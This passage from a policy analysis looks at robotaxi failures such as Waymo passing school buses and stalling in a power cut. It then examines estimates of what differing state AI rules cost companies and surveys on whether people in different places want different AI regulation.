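Some serious robotaxi failures have injured nobody, so crash rates don't reflect them. Austin's school district reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses 19 times between August and late November 2025. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo refused. Waymo updated its software in November and issued a recall covering about 3,000 cars in December. The district recorded more violations in January, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

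The problem also occurred outside Texas. NHTSA had started its own investigation in October after a Waymo passed a school bus in Atlanta. Austin's school district probably found so many cases because its buses have cameras that record passing cars. Every state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, although the rules for divided roads differ, so a national driving test should cover stopping for school buses. The failed update is also a reason for local powers. A ban on robotaxis during school bus hours, which Texas doesn't let Austin impose, would have protected children while Waymo worked on the software.

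On 20 December 2025 a power cut left much of San Francisco without working traffic lights, and Waymo cars stalled in the streets. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that the staff couldn't keep up. The company suspended the service, then changed the software so that cars would have information about a wide power cut and proceed with less help. It also revised its emergency plans. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the transportation authority's board, called for a hearing into Waymo and the electricity company.

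Traffic lights can fail in any city, so the software change helps everywhere, but the effect on traffic depends on how many cars stall and how narrow the streets are. Fifty stalled cars are a nuisance, while several hundred on narrow streets can trap buses and fire engines. A city with a large fleet has good reason to require enough remote staff for the worst hour and a plan for removing cars that won't move.

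Robotaxis have obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco and elsewhere. In March 2026 a Waymo reportedly blocked an ambulance in Austin for about two minutes. A national test can cover whether the cars recognise sirens and police tape, but only local crews know which streets they need clear. Since July 2026, California law has let emergency officials send companies an electronic message to keep their cars out of an area. A common message format would let any city do this without designing its own system.

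Cities do differ in their weather. In April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo recalled its software the next month and limited driving where flash floods were likely. It had also suspended service in San Francisco during a flood warning in December 2025. A national test should check whether cars can recognise deep water, but a city knows which of its underpasses flood first and could tell companies to avoid them.

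None of the five cities in Waymo's figures gets much snow, so neither its record nor the human comparison includes winter driving. The similar results in those cities are no evidence that the cars would do as well in Minneapolis in January. Waymo has tested its cars in snow with people at the wheel, but crash rates from those tests don't measure how well a car drives without them.

| Failure | What differs between cities | Suitable remedy |
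|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Very little | National test, with local limits on hours until a fix works |
| Stalling at dead traffic lights | The number of cars and the width of the streets | Software fix, plus local requirements for staff and recovery |
| Blocking emergency crews | Where the emergency is | National test and message format, with local orders to keep out |
| Driving into floods | Which roads flood | National test, plus local road closures |
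| Driving on snow and ice | Whether the city has them | National winter test, required only where it snows |

The place-based rule in the last row wouldn't need fifty versions. NHTSA or a successor standard could define one winter test, and Minnesota could make passing it a condition of driving there between November and April. Arizona could choose not to require it, so a company that operated only in Phoenix wouldn't have to pay for it.

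## What differing rules cost companies, and how companies respond

Fifty different state winter tests would cost a robotaxi company more than one shared test. The extra cost depends on how much work from one test can be reused for the others, and the same is true of paperwork. Business groups usually quote the total that companies would spend on state AI rules. A uniform rule would save only part of that, because companies would still have to comply with it.

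Suppose a vendor of hiring software spends $40,000 complying with its first state's rule, and 70 percent of that work carries over to each further state. Each further rule then costs $12,000, so complying with five costs $40,000 + 4 × $12,000 = $88,000, less than the $200,000 it would cost if no work carried over. A single rule would cost $40,000, so the other $48,000 comes from having several.

The $88,000 is 8.8 percent of revenue for a vendor earning $1 million and less than 0.01 percent for one earning $1 billion. One national rule would still cost the small vendor 4 percent of revenue, so an exemption for small companies would help it more than uniformity. If Congress replaced the five rules with a stricter one costing $70,000, the vendor would save only $18,000.

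The result depends heavily on the overlap between rules.

| Work each further rule repeats | Cost of five rules | Added cost of having several |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $160,000 |
| 30 percent | $152,000 | $112,000 |
| 70 percent | $88,000 | $48,000 |
| 95 percent | $48,000 | $8,000 |

States can make their rules overlap more without Congress. In 2026 New York replaced its own definition of a large frontier developer with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*, Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored New York's law, said that a patchwork of state laws isn't a great long-run outcome, but that state lawmakers had worked together to avoid one.

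### Hours multiplied by wages

Officials usually estimate compliance costs by listing the tasks a rule creates, guessing how long each takes, and multiplying by wages and the number of companies. California's economists did this in 2024 for the state's rules on automated decisions. As Rinehart (2025) explains in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, the economists allowed 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business in the first year. They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law made automated decisions, so they tried 25, 50 and 100 percent and averaged the results to get $835 million.

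That was one part of a larger package of privacy rules, which the California Department of Finance (2024) estimated would cost $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1 billion a year over ten years. Cybersecurity audits made up $2.1 billion of the first-year cost. The $3.5 billion figure is therefore about four times the cost of California's AI rules alone. The California Privacy Protection Agency then narrowed the package, which cut the first-year estimate by 64 percent, according to the National Law Review (2025). The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* gives a final figure of $4.8 billion over ten years.

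Critics think such figures are too low. CalChamber (2024), the state's main business lobby, objected that the first estimate counted only wages and contractors, not what businesses lose when customers opt out. Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, noted that a small company without its own experts would have to hire consultants. At $148 an hour, a risk assessment that the state priced at $6,768 would cost $17,760. But official estimates can also be too high. Rinehart cites a federal audit of 200 paperwork estimates, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

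California's final form also estimates that a less strict alternative would cost $7.8 billion, more than the $4.8 billion for the rule itself, probably because officials narrowed the rule without updating the figures for the alternatives. The form includes a question about the costs a rule adds by differing from federal rules, but none about the costs it adds by differing from other states' rules. The $4.8 billion is therefore an estimate of what California's rules cost, not of the added cost of having rules that differ from state to state.

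Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) produced the main European figure for the European Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They estimated the time companies would spend on each duty in the draft AI Act, and calculated a yearly cost of €29,277 for a product that took €170,000 to develop, or about 17 percent of the development cost. Their main projection did not subtract the testing and documentation that companies already did, so 17 percent is closer to an upper limit than an average.

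The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), used the Commission's material to conclude that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. It also warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. Most of that would go toward building a quality management system, the written procedures a company uses to control how it makes a product. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that the Commission left this cost out because it believed most AI companies already had such a system. Renda's research institute, CEPS (2021), replied that €193,000 to €330,000 was the cost of an entirely new system. An EU official told Tech Monitor that the €400,000 figure came from an expert on medical devices and described the worst case for a company of 100 people.

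Both sides had a point, since a maker of medical scanners surely has a quality system and a five-person hiring start-up probably doesn't. The bigger uncertainty is how many products count as high-risk. If the 17 percent burden applies to a tenth of AI products, and budgets are similar, the average burden across all products is 1.7 percent. If it applies to a quarter, roughly the share of German start-ups that appliedAI Institute for Europe classed as high-risk, the average is 4.3 percent.

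### The $1 trillion figure for fifty privacy laws

The best-known estimate of the cost of variation itself comes from ITIF, which is partly funded by technology companies and wants a federal privacy law that overrides state ones. In *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022) estimate that fifty state privacy laws would impose costs of $98 billion to $112 billion a year outside the states that passed them, or more than $1 trillion over a decade.

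One study compared the number of privacy restrictions each state had adopted since 2003 with the profits of the state's industries, giving more weight to industries that spend heavily on software. Each additional restriction was associated with 0.39 percent lower profits. The study weighted other states' restrictions by each state's share of national consumer business and advertising. It then considered a scenario in which all fifty states pass laws of varying strictness over fifteen years.

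This method counts restrictions without measuring how much they differ. Suppose every state passed the same law with four restrictions. Each state would score 4 for its own law and almost 4 more for the other forty-nine, because those states' shares add up to nearly one. Under the model, fifty identical laws would cost nearly twice as much as one, even though a company that complied with one would comply with all of them.

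The 0.39 percent figure is also weak evidence of cause. Castro and colleagues allowed for the year, the industry and the size of each state's economy, but not for other lasting differences between, say, California and Alabama. They checked their California result of $46 billion a year against a 2019 state estimate of $55 billion, which they treated as annual although it was a one-time cost of preparing for the law.

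ITIF (2019) had earlier estimated that a single strict federal privacy law would cost about $122 billion a year. Its fifty-state scenario costs $209 billion to $239 billion in total. The two studies used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but by ITIF's numbers more than half of the cost would remain under one strict national law. Even so, *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, uses the $98 billion to $112 billion figure to argue for halting state AI laws, although ITIF had not studied those laws.

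### Job losses from a law that never applied

Most estimates of what state AI laws cost date from 2025 and are based on one study of Colorado's 2024 act. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a business-friendly think tank, estimated that the act would reduce employment by roughly 40,000 jobs in 2030. It assumed that the act would raise production costs by 1 percent in six industries, including finance and healthcare, and used a model of the state's economy to calculate the effect on jobs. When it modelled only the extra work for human resources departments, the estimated loss was 1,480 jobs.

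The institute's other headline estimate, 30,359 lost jobs and $5.5 billion in lost output, relies on a figure from Europe. After the EU's data protection regulation took effect, European start-ups raised about 40 percent less per investment deal than American ones. When the institute applied a drop of that size to growth in Colorado's venture capital, the model showed a loss of 764 jobs. The institute got its headline estimate, about forty times as large, by applying the same drop to the growth of the whole technology sector.

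For the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) scaled the 1 percent to the whole country and warned of 713,000 lost jobs. They described the 1 percent as the Colorado study's projection, though it was the study's starting assumption. They also suggested that a local coffee shop would hesitate to use AI, citing costs of nearly $16,000 a year under California's rules. Those rules cover at most 27,659 small businesses, according to the state's own form, and a coffee shop would almost never meet the thresholds.

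CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) gets most of its total by taking a forecast that AI will raise American output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and attributing that growth to federal override of state laws. The calculation is valid only if the country would get none of that growth while states kept their AI laws. CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

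A June 2026 opinion piece in The Colorado Sun, *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers*, repeated the $5.5 billion figure and cited a Colorado Chamber Foundation report that the act had helped set off an exodus of technology companies. Companies can leave in anticipation of a law, so the claim could be true. But interest rates and office costs also lead companies to move, so testing the claim would require a comparison with similar states that had no such law. An app industry group quoted by S&P Global conceded that the full economic impact of differing state laws "remains uncertain".

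### One employee or $344,000 a project

Bores has argued that a large developer would need about one extra employee to comply with New York's frontier law. Rinehart (2025), a critic of the bill, reached a similar number in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* by asking several language models to read the bill and estimate the work. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 a year afterwards. At about 2,000 hours per full-time year, the first year would require between half an employee and one and a half. One employee costing $300,000 would take 0.06 percent of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million. The hours are language models' guesses about a version of the bill that still required outside audits, and they leave out the cost of holding back a model that the developer judged too dangerous.

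*Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023) reports the spending of PerceptIn, a start-up that made small self-driving vehicles. Wu and Liu were its chief operating officer and chief executive. PerceptIn spent an average of $344,000 per project on compliance and about $150,000 on research and development. In one European city, the company budgeted 20 working days and $10,000 for approval. The city asked for a plan covering 40 risky scenarios, and every answer led to new questions. The process took 400 days and cost $200,000.

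PerceptIn's figures record actual spending, which is rare, but they come from one company whose leaders were arguing for a global standard. Those leaders also counted $500,000 for promotion and preparation in Japan as compliance, because they needed to win officials' trust. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), an opinion piece, cited the $344,000 as evidence against American state laws and noted that PerceptIn had since gone out of business. But the three projects Wu and Liu described were in China, Europe and Japan, and each ran into trouble because the place itself had no settled procedure. A state with unclear law, as Oregon and Minnesota have for robotaxis, could do the same damage even if laws did not differ between states.

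Compliance costs are mostly fixed, so the same rules can mean one employee for one company and a ruinous project for another. In a simulation by Wu and Liu, fixed compliance costs rise from $200,000 to $600,000. A start-up with $2 million in revenue goes from a 13 percent profit margin to a 7 percent loss, while the margin of a company with $20 million in revenue falls from 22 to 20 percent.

### One version for everyone, several versions, or none

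A company that faces a strict rule in one place can follow it everywhere, sell a different version there, or leave. Crenshaw and Richards say the most restrictive state in effect binds national businesses, in line with the theory that a strict market's rules spread. Microsoft, for example, extended the main rights in Europe's data protection law to customers worldwide in 2018, and those in California's privacy law to all Americans in 2020. But following the strictest rule is enough only if it includes what the others require. A vendor that published the bias audit New York City requires would still owe a rejected Colorado applicant an explanation.

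Illinois has the longest record of the other two responses. Its 2008 biometric law requires written consent before a company collects a scan of someone's face, and it lets people sue for $1,000 or more per violation. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that people could sue without showing harm. Sony refused to sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognises faces, in Illinois. Google sold its Nest cameras there with face recognition switched off. When Amazon added recognition of familiar faces to its Ring doorbells in late 2025, it withheld the feature in Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon.

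The law was very probably the cause in these cases, because the same device had the feature in neighboring Indiana on the same day. Sony sold Aibo in Texas, where only the attorney general can enforce a similar law, which suggests that it feared private lawsuits more than the consent requirement. The cause is less clear when a company changes its product everywhere. Facebook paid $650 million to settle an Illinois case and shut down its face recognition worldwide in November 2021, but it was also under pressure from regulators and the public in many countries.

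In August 2025 Illinois banned AI systems from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. In response, the makers of Ash, a mental health chatbot, blocked users in Illinois. Earkick kept its app available but, to avoid the ban, stopped calling it an "empathetic AI counselor" and described it as a chatbot for self-care. General assistants such as ChatGPT, which many people use for the same conversations, also remained available, so the ban may have moved some of Ash's users to products with fewer safeguards. Counting lost apps would overstate the ban's effect, because the therapy app Woebot had closed nationwide a month earlier, and its founder mainly blamed the cost of federal medical-device approval.

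A vendor's size also affects whether it keeps selling in a small state. In the earlier example, a fifth rule costs the vendor $12,000. If the fifth state brings in $50,000 of the vendor's $1 million in sales, at a 10 percent profit margin, the vendor earns only $5,000 there and leaves. A company with $1 billion in sales and the same share there earns $5 million and stays. An unusual rule in a small state can therefore leave its residents with only the largest vendors, even if the rule is cheap to follow.

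### Delayed launches in the EU

Technology companies have repeatedly launched AI products later in the EU than elsewhere and have often blamed EU rules. Because they have an interest in blaming regulation, their explanations need checking against whether the product was also unavailable in other places.

| Product | Delay in the EU | Sign that the rule was the cause | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
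| Google's Bard chatbot | May to July 2023 | Ireland's data protection regulator said Google had not supplied enough information | Little sign of one |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 to March 2025 | EU users could already get it on Macs, which the EU's competition rules for large platforms didn't cover | Apple added French, German, Italian and Spanish in the same update |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 to February 2025 | OpenAI left out the whole EU | It also left out Britain and Switzerland, which EU law doesn't bind |

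The rule almost certainly caused Bard's delay. The Mac comparison is strong evidence that competition law held up Apple's iPhone version, though Apple might have waited for the new languages anyway before promoting it to most Europeans. Sora is the weakest case, although Britain's data protection law closely resembles the EU's and could have caused the same caution.

None of these delays came from the AI Act's high-risk duties, which don't apply yet. They also don't show the effects of a patchwork of rules, since each involved rules shared by the whole EU. A single rule delayed launches in all 27 countries at once, whereas a rule in Ireland alone would have delayed a launch for about five million people. But the delays lasted two to five months, a much smaller loss than if a company never entered the market.

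### The measurements nobody has made

No one has published what a group of companies spent on compliance before and after a state AI rule took effect. Wu and Liu point out that accounting standards don't require companies to report compliance costs separately when the sums are small relative to the business, so the spending is recorded under research or administration. The closest measured evidence is about Europe's data protection regulation, and it suggests that a strict uniform rule can be expensive. Monthly venture deals fell by 17 to 26 percent compared with the United States after the regulation, according to the Common Sense Institute's summary.

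Researchers will have a good chance to measure the overlap in compliance work, rather than assume it is 70 percent, when Colorado's law and California's automated-decision rules start on the same day in January 2027. They could record the hours that vendors spend on compliance in three groups, those with customers only in Colorado, only in California, and in both. If those hours cost similar vendors $30,000 in Colorado, $50,000 in California and $60,000 in both, Colorado's law would have added $10,000 for a vendor already complying in California.

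The value of avoided harm is also missing. California's form puts the benefits of its whole package at $282 billion over ten years, but the only benefit it identifies as quantified is a reduction in cybercrime. It mentions reduced discrimination without giving it a value. The same form predicts 92,000 fewer jobs in 2028 and 358,000 more in 2037, so whether a rule appears to destroy or create jobs can depend on which effects officials include in the economic model.

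Even without an estimate of the harm, officials can work out how much harm a rule would have to prevent to justify its cost. Suppose an applicant wrongly rejected by faulty software loses three months' pay at $4,000 a month. The $12,000 that one more state's rule costs the vendor would then be worth paying if the rule prevented one such rejection that other states' rules would have missed. That seems easy to achieve for a vendor whose software scores 100,000 applicants in that state, but probably too much to expect for one that scores 50, which is a reason to exempt the smallest users even where the rule is a good one.

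## Surveys: whether people in different places want different rules

The cost of having several sets of rules is easier to justify if people in different places want different things. Oates's decentralization theorem assumes that they do, and disagreement within each place isn't enough. If half the people in Denver and half the people in Houston want strict rules on hiring software, giving each city its own rule would satisfy no more people than a single rule for both.

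Statisticians tell these situations apart by splitting the variance of opinion (the average squared distance from the overall average) into the spread among people within each place and the spread among the places' averages. In the earlier example of two states whose own residents disagreed, separate state rules cut the total loss from 32 to 16, so half the variance lay between the states. With squared losses, place-based rules can remove at most the share that lies between places.

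A survey can estimate what share of people in each place want a given rule by asking representative samples the same question. It can't measure differences in conditions, such as how often it snows, which can justify local rules even when everyone wants the same thing.

### Whom should a driverless car spare?

The best-known evidence that people in different places want machines to behave differently comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016. It showed visitors a driverless car about to crash and asked them to choose between two outcomes. In one case, staying on course would kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, and swerving would kill the car's three passengers, one of them a boy. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries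 and territories.

The dilemmas varied nine features, including the characters' age, sex, fitness and social status, how many would die, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Because the website combined the features largely at random, the researchers could estimate each one's separate effect on users' choices. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users spared young characters roughly three times out of four, 49 percentage points more often than old ones.

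An algorithm then sorted 130 countries into three groups by how similar their preferences were. The Western group contained North America and much of Europe, the Eastern group included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern group consisted mainly of Latin America, France and French-influenced territories. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern group also cared more about sparing women and less about sparing humans over pets.

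These are mostly differences of degree. Awad told MIT News (2018) that people broadly shared the main preferences but held them more or less strongly in different countries. Whether a car may consider age at all is a yes-or-no choice, so that rule needs to vary only if some countries want opposite answers. The grouping also exaggerates the contrasts. The researchers first rescaled each preference to have the same spread across countries, so a preference that barely varied counted as much as one that varied a lot.

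The sample is the experiment's main weakness. Visitors chose to take part, so they probably differ from their compatriots, and the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. Awad and colleagues reply that countries culturally closer to the United States also had results closer to the American ones (a correlation of 0.49). This is some evidence that the differences between countries are real, but any country's average could still be inaccurate.

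Some national preferences would also make bad rules. Users in countries with more economic inequality gave more weight to a character's social status. A regulator who followed local opinion there would require cars to favor people of higher status.

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the Moral Machine website never let people say that a car should treat everyone equally. They surveyed 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons and gave a random half of them that option. Of the people who had to choose, 87.7 percent would save women over men. When equal treatment was an option, 97.9 percent wanted the car to treat men and women equally, and about 80 percent wanted it to treat children and elderly people equally.

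In their reply, the Moral Machine researchers pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. When Bigman and Gray reworded the third option in a second study, support for it fell by 16 to 27 points on half the questions, though 92.6 percent still wanted cars to ignore gender. The Moral Machine team also had data from 585,531 users who had set a slider for each preference, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Those users still favoured the young, but they no longer favoured people of higher status. However, each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices rather than at the midpoint, which probably pulled the answers towards those choices.

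Both of Bigman and Gray's national samples came from Western countries, so their results don't show whether the wish for equal treatment varies around the world. Paulo and Bigman later argued that "equally" can mean several things. A car that ignores age and a car that chooses its victim at random both treat people equally in some sense.

Even a perfect survey of these dilemmas would be of little use in writing robotaxi rules. A Brookings article argues that automated cars make a series of decisions under uncertainty, which is very different from a single choice between two known deaths. The failures officials have had to deal with, such as Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses, didn't involve choosing whom to kill.

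### Seven countries and three uses of AI

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, using quotas and weights to match each country's population by age, gender and education. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. The proposals aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

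The first column of figures in the table gives the average answer to a separate question about whether AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The other columns show how many percentage points a feature added to the chance that people chose a proposal. A negative number means they preferred the alternative.

| Country | AI requires regulation | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
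|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.28 | 9 | −3 | 5 |
| China | 5.59 | 1 | 10 | −4 |
| Germany | 5.30 | 21 | 6 | 4 |
| India | 4.77 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| South Africa | 5.07 | 14 | −3 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | 22 | 5 | 3 |
| United States | 5.40 | 17 | 3 | 0 |

The averages in the first column are close together, while answers within each country vary widely. Based on the published averages and spreads, I estimate that about 3 percent of the variance lies between countries. Careless answers inflate the spread within countries, and 39 percent of respondents failed a strict attention check. But even if carelessness accounted for half of that spread, the share between countries would be only about 5 percent.

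Asking people whether they agree that AI requires regulation is too vague to support strong conclusions about rules, because people who want a light code of conduct and people who want a licensing system can both strongly agree. People of different nationalities also use rating scales differently. Chinese respondents, for example, rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did.

The choices between proposals avoid that problem and show larger national differences. When two proposals had different aims, British respondents chose the safety one roughly 70 percent of the time and Chinese respondents about 51 percent, after adjusting for pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. Respondents in no country preferred innovation, but the preference for safety in China and India was small enough that it could be due to chance. Britain and China might therefore reasonably set rules of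 different strictness.

Opinion also varies with social position. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional jobs favoured safety 8.5 percentage points less than those with none of these. This gap is wider than the one between Britain and the United States, although it could partly reflect which countries the well-off respondents came from.

The experiment also compared uses of AI. Aiming at safety rather than innovation raised a proposal's chances by 12 points for the workplace, 12 for policing and 14 for war. All three uses can do serious harm, so these similar results don't show that people want the same rules for every use. The survey didn't ask about film recommendations or spam filters, for which people might well accept lighter rules. The preference for international rules was strongest for war, at 5 points, compared with about 2 for the other uses. This fits the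 theory that spillovers justify wider rules.

### Trust in one's own government

National differences are larger when surveys ask whom people trust. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025) asked adults in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The share who did ranged from 22 percent in Greece to 89 percent in India, with a median of 55 percent. According to IT-Online, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States and another 8,628 in two American surveys.

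Trusting a regulator is different from wanting regulation. Indian respondents had the highest trust in Pew's survey but the lowest average support for regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's, where they also preferred international rules to national ones. Greeks who distrust their government's handling of AI might want no rules, or strict rules that somebody else enforces, and the trust question doesn't show which.

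Greece and Germany are both bound by the AI Act, but about two-thirds or more of Germans trust their country to regulate AI, three times the Greek share. Different national rules would do nothing about that gap, since the two countries already share the same law, so the gap is more relevant to enforcement. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that a median of 54 percent in nine member countries trusted the EU to regulate AI, so central enforcement may be easier to accept in countries where people doubt their own officials.

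*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed over 48,000 people in an even larger set of 47 countries and also found general demand for regulation. The New Times reports that 70 percent believed regulation was needed and only 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems. Jersey Finance's *Global Study* adds that 43 percent thought the current rules adequate. These averages combine countries with very different laws, so people who called their rules inadequate were not all judging the same rules.

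### Do American states disagree with each other?

The largest state-by-state survey, by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, questioned nearly 21,000 American adults between April and June 2025. According to the Shorenstein Center's *CHIP50 Report #116* (2025), in every state more people worried about too little regulation than about too much. More than a third were unsure.

Northeastern Global News' *Half of US adults now use AI* reports that views on AI oversight did not follow the usual divide between Republican and Democratic states. People in Missouri and Washington State worried most about too little oversight, and people in New York and Tennessee worried most about too much. These rankings deserve little weight, because an even split would give only about 420 respondents per state. Samples of that size would typically produce a gap of around 11 points between the highest and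 lowest states even if 40 percent of people in every state held the same view. New York has gone further than most states in regulating AI, so if New Yorkers really are among the most wary of regulation, their state's laws are a poor guide to their opinions.

The differences between parties are clearer. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. It found that 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 77 percent among Democrats, 72 percent among independents and 53 percent among Republicans.

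Differences between the parties don't produce large differences between states, because every state contains many people from both parties. Suppose one state is 60 percent Democratic and 40 percent Republican, another is the reverse, and people in each party answer as they do nationally. Majorities of about 67 percent in the first state and 63 percent in the second would then say the government had done too little. The states would differ by about 5 points before rounding, compared with 24 points between the parties.

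### Washington should lead, but not stop the states

The answers about which government should regulate AI seem contradictory until one compares the questions.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media and Echelon Insights, May 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI safety laws | Strong opposition across parties |
| TechNet and Morning Consult, June 2025 | Whether a patchwork of state laws on AI development would entrench big developers | 69 percent agreed |
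| Institute for Family Studies and YouGov, June 2025 | The moratorium on state AI regulation in the House budget bill | Three to one against |
| Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Whether the federal government or the states should take the lead | 52 percent chose the federal government |

The sponsors of the first three polls all had a stake in the answers. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called the ban "reckless" in the press release announcing its results, *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). The Institute for Family Studies, which opposed the override, reported its poll of 763 people in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). TechNet, which represents technology companies, reported its poll of 2,065 registered voters in *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025).

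Wording probably affects these results a great deal. People are more likely to defend "safety laws" and to object to a "patchwork." They also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, which would raise TechNet's 69 percent. The Institute for Family Studies found that Americans had not known about the ban when the House passed it, so many respondents were probably forming an opinion as they answered.

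These results can all be true. TechNet's poll asked only about laws on developing AI, while the moratorium covered most state AI laws and put nothing in their place. Someone could want Congress to regulate how companies build models and also object to suspending Colorado's hiring law for ten years. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium matched public opinion as these polls measured it, but neither the vote nor the polls tested support for replacing state laws with strict federal rules.

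Annenberg's question had no sponsor with an obvious interest in the result, but "take the lead" is ambiguous because it could mean setting either a national floor or a national ceiling. The 52 percent result is also within the poll's 3.5-point margin of error of an even split, so it is weak evidence for either side.

### Which rules, how strict, and who writes them

People in different places mostly want AI rules to have the same aims. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the preference for safety held in all seven countries. In all fifty American states, more people worried about too little regulation than too much. The strongest preferences in the Moral Machine experiment were also widely shared, though it is the weakest evidence of the three.

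People in different countries seem to differ on how strict AI rules should be. The gap between a 22-point preference for safety in Britain and a 1-point preference in China is large enough to justify different national rules where harm stays local. The evidence for such differences between American states is much weaker, so there is less reason for fifty separate rules for the same use.

People in different countries have opposing preferences about who should write the rules. Chinese respondents favoured rules written by government and set nationally, while Brazilians leaned slightly towards rules written by companies and favoured international ones. Trust in one's own government also varies greatly between countries. These differences support letting each country decide who writes and enforces its rules, but countries could do that and still adopt the same duties, as EU members have largely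 done.

Trust can also depend on who is in power. In Pew's American data, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, a few months after President Trump returned to office. Because some of that gap may reverse under a Democratic president, it is a poor reason to move powers permanently to Washington or to the states.

A more useful American poll would describe one duty, such as New York City's yearly bias audit, to several hundred people in each state and ask whether they wanted it. It would also ask whether Congress should require it and whether states should be free to go further. The answers would show how much of the disagreement is between states rather than within them, and whether people who want the federal government to lead want a national minimum that states can exceed or a limit that they can't.
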